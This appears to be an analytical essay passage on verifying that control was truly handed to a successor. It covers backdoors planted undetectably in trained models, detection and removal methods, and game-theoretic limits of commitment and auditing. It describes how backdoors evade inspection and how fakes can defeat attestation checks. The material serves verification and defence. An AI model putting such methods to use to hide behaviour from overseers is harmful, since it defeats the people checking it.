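Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. They considered a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. They proved two main results:

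- For any classifier, the trainer can plant a backdoor that an observer can't detect by asking the model questions. No feasible amount of questioning will find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and it doesn't cover an observer who examines the weights.
- For two simple types of network, the trainer can hide the backdoor even from an observer who has all the weights and the training data. Both types have a single hidden layer and start from random features. One proof assumes that certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers, are hard. The other assumes that it is hard to find a planted pattern in random data.

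In the second result, the trainer runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An observer could therefore verify every step of the training and still receive a backdoored model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to a class of deeper networks. The result requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve the differences between inputs, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. Anyone with the trainer's secret can take any input and find a different one that the model treats as almost the same. A successor that compares invoices with an approved example might then accept one that it should reject.

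If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the statistical difference between honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), which is small when the compression is strong. No test can tell them apart better than that, even with unlimited computing power. The trainer's advantage over everyone else in finding such pairs of inputs grows roughly as 2ⁿᐟᵐ. Honest models also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them in a feasible time if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The observer must therefore determine whether the transferor has kept a secret, as with a copied key.

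These proofs don't cover large language models as companies ordinarily train them. Other researchers have extended the results to some language models, but their method requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical. They also note that in one of the 2022 designs, people without the key can find altered inputs that work at least as well as the trainer's.

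### Watching a model being trained

Joint construction helps more with readable code than with a trained model. B can read a short program, compile it with its own tools and watch the machine being built. If the successor is a model, B also has to control the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the observer could supply them, or that both sides could generate them together. For example, A picks a random string and publishes its hash, B announces its own string, and A then reveals the first string so they can combine the two bit by bit. The hash prevents A from changing its string after seeing B's, and B has to choose without knowing A's.

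A could still try to plant a backdoor through the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach the model which inputs are triggers, an observer can learn the same rule by running the same training on the same number of labeled examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

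That is encouraging, but the observer needs labeled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. Defenders might get them from adversarial testing or after an attack, but a transferor that is waiting to use the backdoor for one large payment will not have provided any.

Who designs the training also matters. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verifying a computation is much easier when both sides have agreed on the method than when one side supplies the expertise. To save money, A and B might also start from an existing model and train it a little further. B would then have witnessed only the last stage, and further training may not remove what the model already contains. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proves that anyone can convert a network into one that behaves identically and that the usual training method then leaves unchanged.

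### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove any backdoor without first checking for one to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers, keeps only the remainder after division by some n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and someone wants 20 + 30. She picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57 and 30 − 57, which should give 77 and 73. She then has it add those results, which should give 50 because the 57s cancel out. Each of the three additions has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. She repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which makes an error very unlikely.

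Someone who planted a wrong answer for 20 + 30 gains little, because the program almost never receives that question. The 2024 paper does something similar for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other functions, including shallow decision trees. Its method assumes nothing about how the model works inside and needs no access to the weights. But it requires knowing the form of the correct answers, and no such form is known for negotiating a contract or judging whether a supplier has delivered.

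Limiting the model's authority with an encumbered key is probably safer for most successors. The key's rules could forbid any payment to the transferor. A hidden command could still make the model pay one of the transferor's friends, so the rules also need to limit amounts and recipients. A hidden command can do more damage when the rules leave more decisions to the model.

### The promise that Enron left out of the contract

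A successor can also be bound by an unwritten understanding between people. In December 1999 the energy company Enron risked missing its earnings target and couldn't find an industry buyer for its interest in three power-generating barges off the coast of Nigeria. The bank Merrill Lynch agreed to buy the interest for $28 million but put in only $7 million. Enron lent the other $21 million to the company Merrill used for the purchase, with no claim on Merrill itself. Enron recorded about $12 million in earnings from the sale.

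On paper, Enron had sold the interest. But according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint*, Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, assured Merrill by phone that it would not lose money and would be out of the deal within six months. He said the guarantee couldn't be in writing because Enron couldn't then record a gain. The Fifth Circuit's *USA v. Brown* (2006) recounts that the first draft of the agreement mentioned a promise to buy the interest back. Those words were struck through in a later draft and left out of the signed version.

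On 29 June 2000 a partnership that Fastow ran bought Merrill's interest for $7,525,000. The deal had worked like a loan, since the extra $525,000 is exactly six months' interest on $7 million at 15% a year. Merrill had also received a $250,000 fee, so it made $775,000 in total.

The SEC's account consists of allegations. One Merrill executive told the bank's lawyer at the time that Enron had agreed only to try to find another buyer. A jury convicted four Merrill executives of conspiracy and wire fraud. The Fifth Circuit reversed those convictions because it rejected one of the prosecution's legal theories, but upheld one executive's convictions for perjury and obstruction. Another of the four later settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its allegations.

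An outsider could have noticed some odd features of the sale if Enron had disclosed them. Enron lent the buyer three-quarters of the price. The Merrill group that handled the purchase had no experience in Africa, and Merrill didn't actively monitor its investment afterward. When an energy company eventually bought the barges from Fastow's partnership, it negotiated with Enron's own division. As in the Pugachev case, how people treated the property was more informative than the documents. But much of this evidence appeared only after Enron had reported its earnings.

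Merrill had a reason to rely on an unwritten promise. Enron had paid it about $40 million in fees in 1999, and both sides expected more business. An observer should therefore ask what the transferor and successor can still do for each other. If the transferor really shuts down, as in Freeman's procedure, it can't reward its successor later, though a partner might do so for it.

A simple program can carry out a commitment to the transferor only if that commitment is in its code or stored data. A trained model might also do a favor that the transferor requested in a conversation still in its memory, so the observer has to inspect the memory as well as the weights.

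### How accountants test for surrender

Accountants have to decide whether a company has sold its loans or merely borrowed against them. The US standard for transfers of financial assets, ASC 860, treats a transfer as a sale only if the seller has surrendered control. As EY (2025) and Deloitte's *On the Radar* explain, there are three conditions:

- The assets are beyond the reach of the seller and its creditors, even if the seller goes bankrupt.
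- The buyer is free to sell or pledge the assets. A restriction on this counts against a sale if it also gives the seller more than a trivial benefit.
- The seller keeps no effective control, for example through a right to buy the assets back.

Deloitte's *3.7 Examples Illustrating the Application of ASC 860-10* describes a company that transfers loans in June but can buy them back at a fixed price until the end of December. Because of that option, the company has to account for the transfer as borrowing, although it would otherwise have been a sale.

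Accountants must also consider every arrangement that the parties made at the time of the transfer or with it in mind. According to IAS Plus, the earlier standard didn't explicitly require this. Under the current wording, a promise like Fastow's would count even though it wasn't in the contract. The standard might not have applied to the barges, since it mainly covers financial assets such as loans. It also includes no method for discovering a promise that both sides are hiding.

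For the first condition, companies often need a lawyer's opinion that the sale would survive the seller's bankruptcy. PwC's *3.5 Legal isolation of transferred financial assets* (2024) warns that the lawyers often assume the seller was solvent when it made the transfer. An observer who receives such an opinion should check that assumption.

The second condition doesn't suit a surrender well. A successor that must follow a known policy usually isn't free to sell what it holds, and this restriction benefits the transferor by making its promise believable. Asking who can lift the restriction would be more useful.

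### Undoing a handover by agreement

Even without a hidden command or secret promise, the transferor and successor may later both stand to gain from changing the terms. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) notes that many economists had treated contracts with lenders or managers as commitments without considering this possibility. A company can cancel a contract as soon as the other party agrees, whereas it can't easily recover the money it spent on a factory.

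*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) studies an established company that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. In an example with made-up numbers, the company earns 10 and the rival earns 0 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the company can share the market or fight by producing so much that prices collapse.

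| After the rival enters | Company | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Share the market | 4 | 3 |
| Fight | 2 | −4 |

Without a contract, the company would earn 4 by sharing the market and 2 by fighting, so it would share, and the rival enters. The company therefore promises to pay its workers 5 if it shares the market. Sharing would now leave it with −1, so it would rather fight, and the rival should stay out.

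But suppose the rival enters anyway. If the company fights, it gets 2 and the workers get nothing. If it instead pays the workers 1 to cancel the contract and then shares the market, it keeps 3, so the company and the workers both gain. The rival can predict this, so the contract doesn't deter it from entering. Dewatripont reached the same conclusion for cases where everyone has the same information.

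Private information can preserve the commitment, as Dewatripont also showed. Suppose half of such companies have higher costs and would get −2 from a fight. They would rather share and pay the workers 5, which leaves them with −1. The workers can't tell which type of company employs them.

The low-cost company will pay at most 2 to cancel the contract, because sharing earns it only 2 more than fighting. The workers refuse any offer of 2 or less, because it could come from either type of company and refusing gives them an even chance of collecting 5, which is worth 2.5 on average. Only a high-cost company would offer more than 2, and the workers can get the full 5 from that company by refusing. The contract therefore survives. A rival that enters has an even chance of a fight and loses 0.5 on average, so it stays out.

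This works only because the workers are suspicious of any offer to cancel. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) examines more generally which commitments can survive in this way. It finds that if outsiders can see the contract, the second mover can still choose the most profitable strategy that would survive renegotiation. The observer would have to see the contract and also know what each party knows, which is a demanding requirement.

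A simpler remedy is to require the observer's consent to any change. This works for promises, since a supplier waiting for payment won't agree to let the successor keep the money. It doesn't work for threats, because a rival facing a price war would agree to call it off. If the surrender is meant to support a threat, the successor must refuse to change course even when everyone involved asks it to.

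### A successor that nobody can buy

The workers in the example renegotiate because they want money. A successor that values nothing the transferor could offer has no reason to accept a new deal, and a program with no procedure for changing its rules cannot accept one. In either case, the handover is more like money spent on a factory than like a contract. Dewatripont's problem doesn't arise, because only the transferor could gain from cancelling.

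A successor that wants to raise as much money as possible for a hospital can be persuaded to return control by a large enough donation to the hospital. A successor with a rule against ever returning control is safer, because the size of the offer makes no difference. But the observer has to verify that the rule is in the running program and that nobody else can change it. If the owner of the successor's server can replace the program, the transferor can negotiate with the owner to regain control.

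Such a rule disadvantages the transferor because nobody can correct the successor if it makes a mistake or circumstances change. A transferor will therefore want a successor whose judgment it trusts, and the obvious choice is one that shares its goals.

Suppose a charity that funds malaria research hands its money to a successor with the same aims, and the successor promises to pay a laboratory $1 million for future work. Once the work is done, both the charity and the successor may think the $1 million would save more lives elsewhere. The successor would then withhold the payment without a hidden command or bribe from the charity, unless it also values keeping its promises or has a rule that forces it to pay.

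A successor with different goals would have less reason to do the charity a favor, but it might also spend the rest of the money on things the charity doesn't care about. Dai's jointly built machine is a compromise. It gives weight to the goals of both A and B, so it treats any harm to B as bad. A transferor that designs its successor alone will usually prefer one that thinks as it does, which is also the kind most likely to give the resources back when asked.

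## How much doubt a commitment can survive

An observer can rarely be certain that a surrender is real, but it may not need to be. How much doubt it can tolerate depends on what it would lose by being wrong. A pedestrian who sees a truck rolling downhill, for example, gets out of the way without checking whether anyone is at the wheel.

### The odds at which a rival yields

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose the transferor announces that it has handed control to a successor that never swerves. The observer has to decide whether to swerve without knowing if this is true. If it is false, the transferor will swerve at the last moment. The table shows the observer's payoffs.

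| Observer's choice | Surrender is real | Surrender is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | −1 | −1 |
| Stand firm | −10 | +1 |

If p is the probability that the surrender is real, standing firm has an expected payoff of (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. This is worse than the −1 from giving way once p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The observer may therefore give way even if it thinks the announcement is probably a bluff.

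If a collision costs the observer only 2, standing firm is worth 1 − 3p, and the observer yields only when p exceeds 2/3. For a collision that costs C, the threshold is 2/(1 + C), so the worse the threatened collision, the weaker the evidence that can make the observer yield.

Promises are often harder to make believable than threats. Suppose a supplier spends $95 on goods, and the successor has promised to pay $100 on delivery. The supplier gains $5 if the surrender is real and loses $95 if the transferor takes the money back first, so it should ship only if p, the probability that the surrender is real, is above 95%. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that a hidden copy existed, and had no other evidence, would need 15 years of silence to reach 95%.

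### How many fakes a test can let through

Suppose the observer has a test that every real surrender passes and that a fake passes with probability f. Before the test, the observer thinks 10% of announced surrenders are real. Out of 1,000 announcements, 100 would be real and all of them would pass, along with about 900f of the fakes. An announcement that passes is therefore real with probability 100/(100 + 900f).

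When the loss from a collision is 10, this exceeds 2/11 as long as f is below 0.5, so a test that catches slightly more than half of all fakes is good enough. When the loss is 2, f has to be below about 0.056, so the test has to catch at least 17 fakes in 18. The next table gives the largest share of fakes that can pass before the observer should ignore the result.

| Share of announcements that are real | Chicken, collision costs 10 | Chicken, collision costs 2 | Supplier |
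|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6% | 0.58% |
| 50% | No test needed | 50% | 5.3% |

### Cheats respond to the test

The share of announcements that are real depends on the test, because the test affects whether transferors choose to surrender or fake it. Suppose the transferor in Chicken gets +1 if the observer yields, −1 if the transferor swerves and −10 in a collision. If the observer stands firm, a transferor that really surrendered loses 10, while one that faked can still swerve and lose only 1. If fakes always pass the test, faking is safer and has no disadvantage, so every transferor should fake. Observers can work this out, and they will then disbelieve every announcement.

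A test that catches half the fakes gives transferors a reason to be honest, but only if observers nearly always accept the result. If observers always accept it, a real surrender earns 1 and a fake earns 0 on average. If one observer in ten stands firm anyway, both average −0.1. If more than one in ten do, faking is the better choice. A faker that fails the test loses only 1, which it would probably have lost anyway if it had made no announcement, so it helps to require a deposit that the faker forfeits if caught.

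Some people falsely claim to have given up control when nobody can check. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an experiment in which one player could either decide how to divide some money with a second player or let a third party decide. The second player couldn't verify who had decided. A significant share of the players who made the decision themselves claimed to have delegated it.

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) uses a model to show that making a test more accurate can backfire. Applicants who want approval choose how much effort to put into looking good, which is easier for better applicants. The person in charge sees their effort plus some random error. Reducing the error helps directly, because fewer idle applicants pass by luck and fewer diligent ones fail. But it also makes effort more likely to succeed, so more unqualified applicants try. When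 the test is already very accurate, little error remains to remove, and the harm from these additional unqualified applicants outweighs the benefit.

The problem disappears in the model if the person in charge can commit in advance to a high enough standard. An observer could do something similar by publishing what evidence it will accept and refusing to accept less later.

The result also depends on weak applicants being able to buy a good score. A transferor that uses attested hardware can do the equivalent by paying to break the processor, and such an attack becomes more valuable as observers entrust more to one type of processor. By contrast, no feasible amount of money would produce a second signature from a one-shot key.

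### A little noise and Bagwell's problem

An observer's trust in the transferor can undermine a commitment. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that moving first loses its advantage if the other side sees the move with even slight noise. Oechssler and Schlag (1997) set out a simple version in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, with two firms: a leader that decides how much to produce and a follower that responds. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

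| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader produces a normal amount | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces a lot, the follower produces little, and the leader gets 2. If the follower sees nothing, the leader does better producing a normal amount whatever the follower does, so both produce normal amounts and each get 1. The leader therefore gains 1 from being seen to commit.

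Now suppose the follower gets a report that is wrong 1% of the time, and everybody is sure the leader will produce a lot. If the report says the leader produced a normal amount, the follower assumes the report is wrong and produces little anyway. The leader can then get 3 by producing a normal amount, so the expectation that it will produce a lot can't last. However small the chance of error, the only pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning a stable outcome in which nobody randomizes, is for both firms to produce normal amounts.

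Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomization. With 1% noise, there is another equilibrium in which the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report of a normal amount is equally likely to be a mistake or the truth, so the follower is indifferent between its two responses. After such a report, it produces a normal amount about 51% of the time, just often enough to keep the leader from deviating more. The leader gets about 1.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. With noise ε, the leader gets 2 − ε/(1 − 2ε), which is still 1.875 when one report in ten is wrong. This equilibrium exists when the noise is at most 25%.

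Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, at least one equilibrium outcome of the noise-free game approximately survives when followers observe the leaders' moves with a little noise. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, found an exception when the leader must buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price. A transferor that needs a particular company's hardware might be in that position.

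It isn't obvious which equilibrium people would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens defend theirs with a general theory of how rational players choose among equilibria. Oechssler and Schlag studied populations that learn by imitation or trial and error, and most of their learning processes allowed or favored the outcome without commitment. In one class of these processes, a population larger than 1/ε, where ε is the noise level, always reaches that outcome in the long run. With 1% noise, slightly more than 100 players would be enough.

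Commitment survived noise better in the laboratory than Bagwell predicted. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had economics students play a similar game for five rounds, with 20 leaders at each level of noise. With 1% noise, 13 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. The test was small and short, but play moved away from Bagwell's prediction at both noise levels.

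Bagwell's result also requires the set of possible signals to be the same whatever the leader does, a condition that Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026) state precisely in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*. The test described earlier violates this condition because a real surrender never fails the test. A failure therefore proves that the surrender is fake, and the observer has no reason to excuse it.

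In the example with two firms, suppose a leader that produces a lot always gets an accurate report, while one that produces a normal amount escapes detection with probability f. Deviating earns 3f + (1 − f), or 1 + 2f, which is no better than 2 if f is at most 0.5. The leader then commits, and nobody has to randomize. Bagwell's problem arises when honest surrenders sometimes fail the check, because the observer then has an innocent explanation for any failure. A builder should therefore work hard to remove harmless causes of failure, such as the dates that some compilers insert in their output.

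Small measurement errors don't have to ruin a commitment. Greinecker and colleagues consider a follower who sees the leader's output to within some margin of error. If that margin is small enough, the leader keeps nearly all its advantage in every equilibrium where both sides respond sensibly to whatever they see.

The effort of checking can cause the same trouble as noise. Reading a successor's source code might take an engineer a month, and an observer who is already sure what it says has no reason to read it. But if nobody will read it, the transferor can use different code. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that even a small cost of observing can eliminate the value of commitment in many standard games, although less than perfectly rational players restore it. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds that an equilibrium with randomization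 preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal. This suggests that unpredictable audits may be enough for a surrender, provided somebody carries them out.

### Delegates with secret instructions

Delegation is a powerful way to commit when everyone can read the delegate's instructions and nobody can change them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that it can then support a range of outcomes that the players couldn't otherwise reach. Delegation is much less useful when the instructions are secret, so that an observer can see that a successor exists but not what rules it follows.

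Katz (1991) concluded in *Game-Playing Agents* that a contract between a principal and a delegate can't change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes if outsiders can't see the contract and two assumptions hold. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The assumptions are that the principal and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract solves the usual problems of getting a delegate to do the job well. Intuitively, a principal whose instructions are secret can always give whichever ones suit it best, so the observer expects the delegate to act as the principal would have.

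Katz added that these assumptions usually fail. For example, a company might pay its salespeople a commission simply to make them work harder, but the commission would also make them unwilling to turn down a sale. An observer who knows why such terms exist can rely on them without reading the contract. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which secret delegation helps, even though the players could play the game themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate instructions or financial incentives, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement.

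Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out that Katz's result doesn't cover an observer who can see whether there is a delegate. In their example, a proposer can offer a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who plays for herself would accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

Suppose the responder can hire a delegate at a total cost of $1. A tough contract pays the delegate only if he refuses $1 or accepts $5, while a weak one pays him for accepting either offer. If the proposer can read the contract and it is tough, he offers $5, and the responder keeps $4 after paying the delegate. If the proposer can see only that the responder has a delegate, he should still offer $5 when he thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough.

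This case has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires no one, because the proposer would suspect a weak contract and offer $1 anyway. In the other, she hires a delegate, usually on a tough contract, and gets $5. Koçkesen and Ok find hiring more plausible, since a responder wouldn't pay a delegate to accept an offer she could have accepted herself for free.

Their argument is less convincing for a surrender of control. Hiring a delegate is evidence of toughness only because it costs something, and a fake handover may be very cheap. The responder also gains nothing from the tough contract once the proposer has decided to offer $5, and if he might offer $1 by mistake, she does better with the weak one. They also assume that she can't renegotiate with the delegate later. An observer who can read the successor's rules doesn't have to rely on this argument.

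### Several checks with one weakness

An observer can get stronger evidence by combining tests. Suppose an attestation report misses 10% of fakes, an inspection of the transferor's records misses 20%, and interviews with its staff miss 30%. If they miss fakes independently, the probability that all three miss the same fake is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. An observer who was initially 10% sure that a surrender was real would be 94.9% sure after it passed all three. This is more than enough for either version of Chicken, but just short of what the supplier needs.

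Now suppose that the three checks are reports from enclaves made by the same manufacturer. Each still misses 10%, 20% or 30% of fakes overall, but 8% of fakes use a stolen manufacturer's key that defeats all three. Together the checks now miss about 8.1% of fakes, only slightly better than the 10% missed by the best check alone. After all three checks pass, the observer is only 58% sure that the commitment is real, and should stand firm if a collision means a loss of 2. A fourth enclave from the same manufacturer could not bring the combined miss rate below 8%.

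Checks with a common owner are also liable to fail together, as at Multichain. An observer choosing a second check should therefore ask what could make both fail at once. A mediocre check that depends on different people and equipment can reduce doubt more than a second excellent check of the same kind.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of three checks wrongly fails 5% of real surrenders, about 14% will fail at least one. The observer will be tempted to excuse some failures, which brings back Bagwell's problem.

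The checks also have to cover every claim in a surrender. An observer might be 90% sure of each of the four claims (transfer, exclusivity, irrevocability and independence). If the doubts are independent, it is only 0.9⁴, or 66%, sure that all four are true, slightly below the 2/3 it needs when the loss from a collision is 2. A fifth test of whether the successor can sign would hardly help, so the observer should instead check whichever claim it doubts most.

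### What it costs to have no way back

Surrendering control is risky for the transferor because it can't be undone if the successor contains a bug or the observer never receives the announcement. In Chicken, a transferor that really surrenders control gets 1 − 11s on average, where s is the chance that the observer stands firm anyway. If its alternative is to back down and lose 1, it should surrender control only if it is at least 82% sure that the observer will yield. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems' ability to make commitments can backfire by "preventing recourse in high-stakes scenarios" and by enabling extortion and brinkmanship.

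Builders therefore tend to keep some way to regain control. Suppose that the observer is 90% sure the handover took place, but knows that the transferor also kept a recovery key with a 70% chance of working in time to prevent a collision. The probability that nobody can stop the successor is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The observer should still yield if a collision means a loss of 10, but not if it means a loss of 2. With the larger loss, the key reduces the transferor's expected loss from 10 to 3.7 if the observer doesn't yield. When the stakes are high, a recovery route that works only some of the time can make a commitment much less dangerous and still leave the observer reason to yield.

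A supplier is harder to reassure, because it worries that the transferor will use the same route to take back the money. Timing can help, as with TEE_HEE's seven-day release. A recovery request that takes 30 days to go through is harmless to a bargain that ends within a week. Requiring the observer's signature for recovery protects a promise but not a threat, as with any renegotiation.

Another option is for the resources to return automatically if the successor has signed nothing for 90 days. This recovers the resources if the successor's machine breaks, but a transferor that can cut off the successor's power or network connection can also trigger the return. The observer would need to know who hosts the successor and whether it can run somewhere else.

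The transferor can also limit the damage by surrendering less. A company that wants to guarantee a supplier a $1 million payment can put only that amount under the successor's control. A bug can then cost the company at most $1 million, and the supplier has a much smaller arrangement to check.
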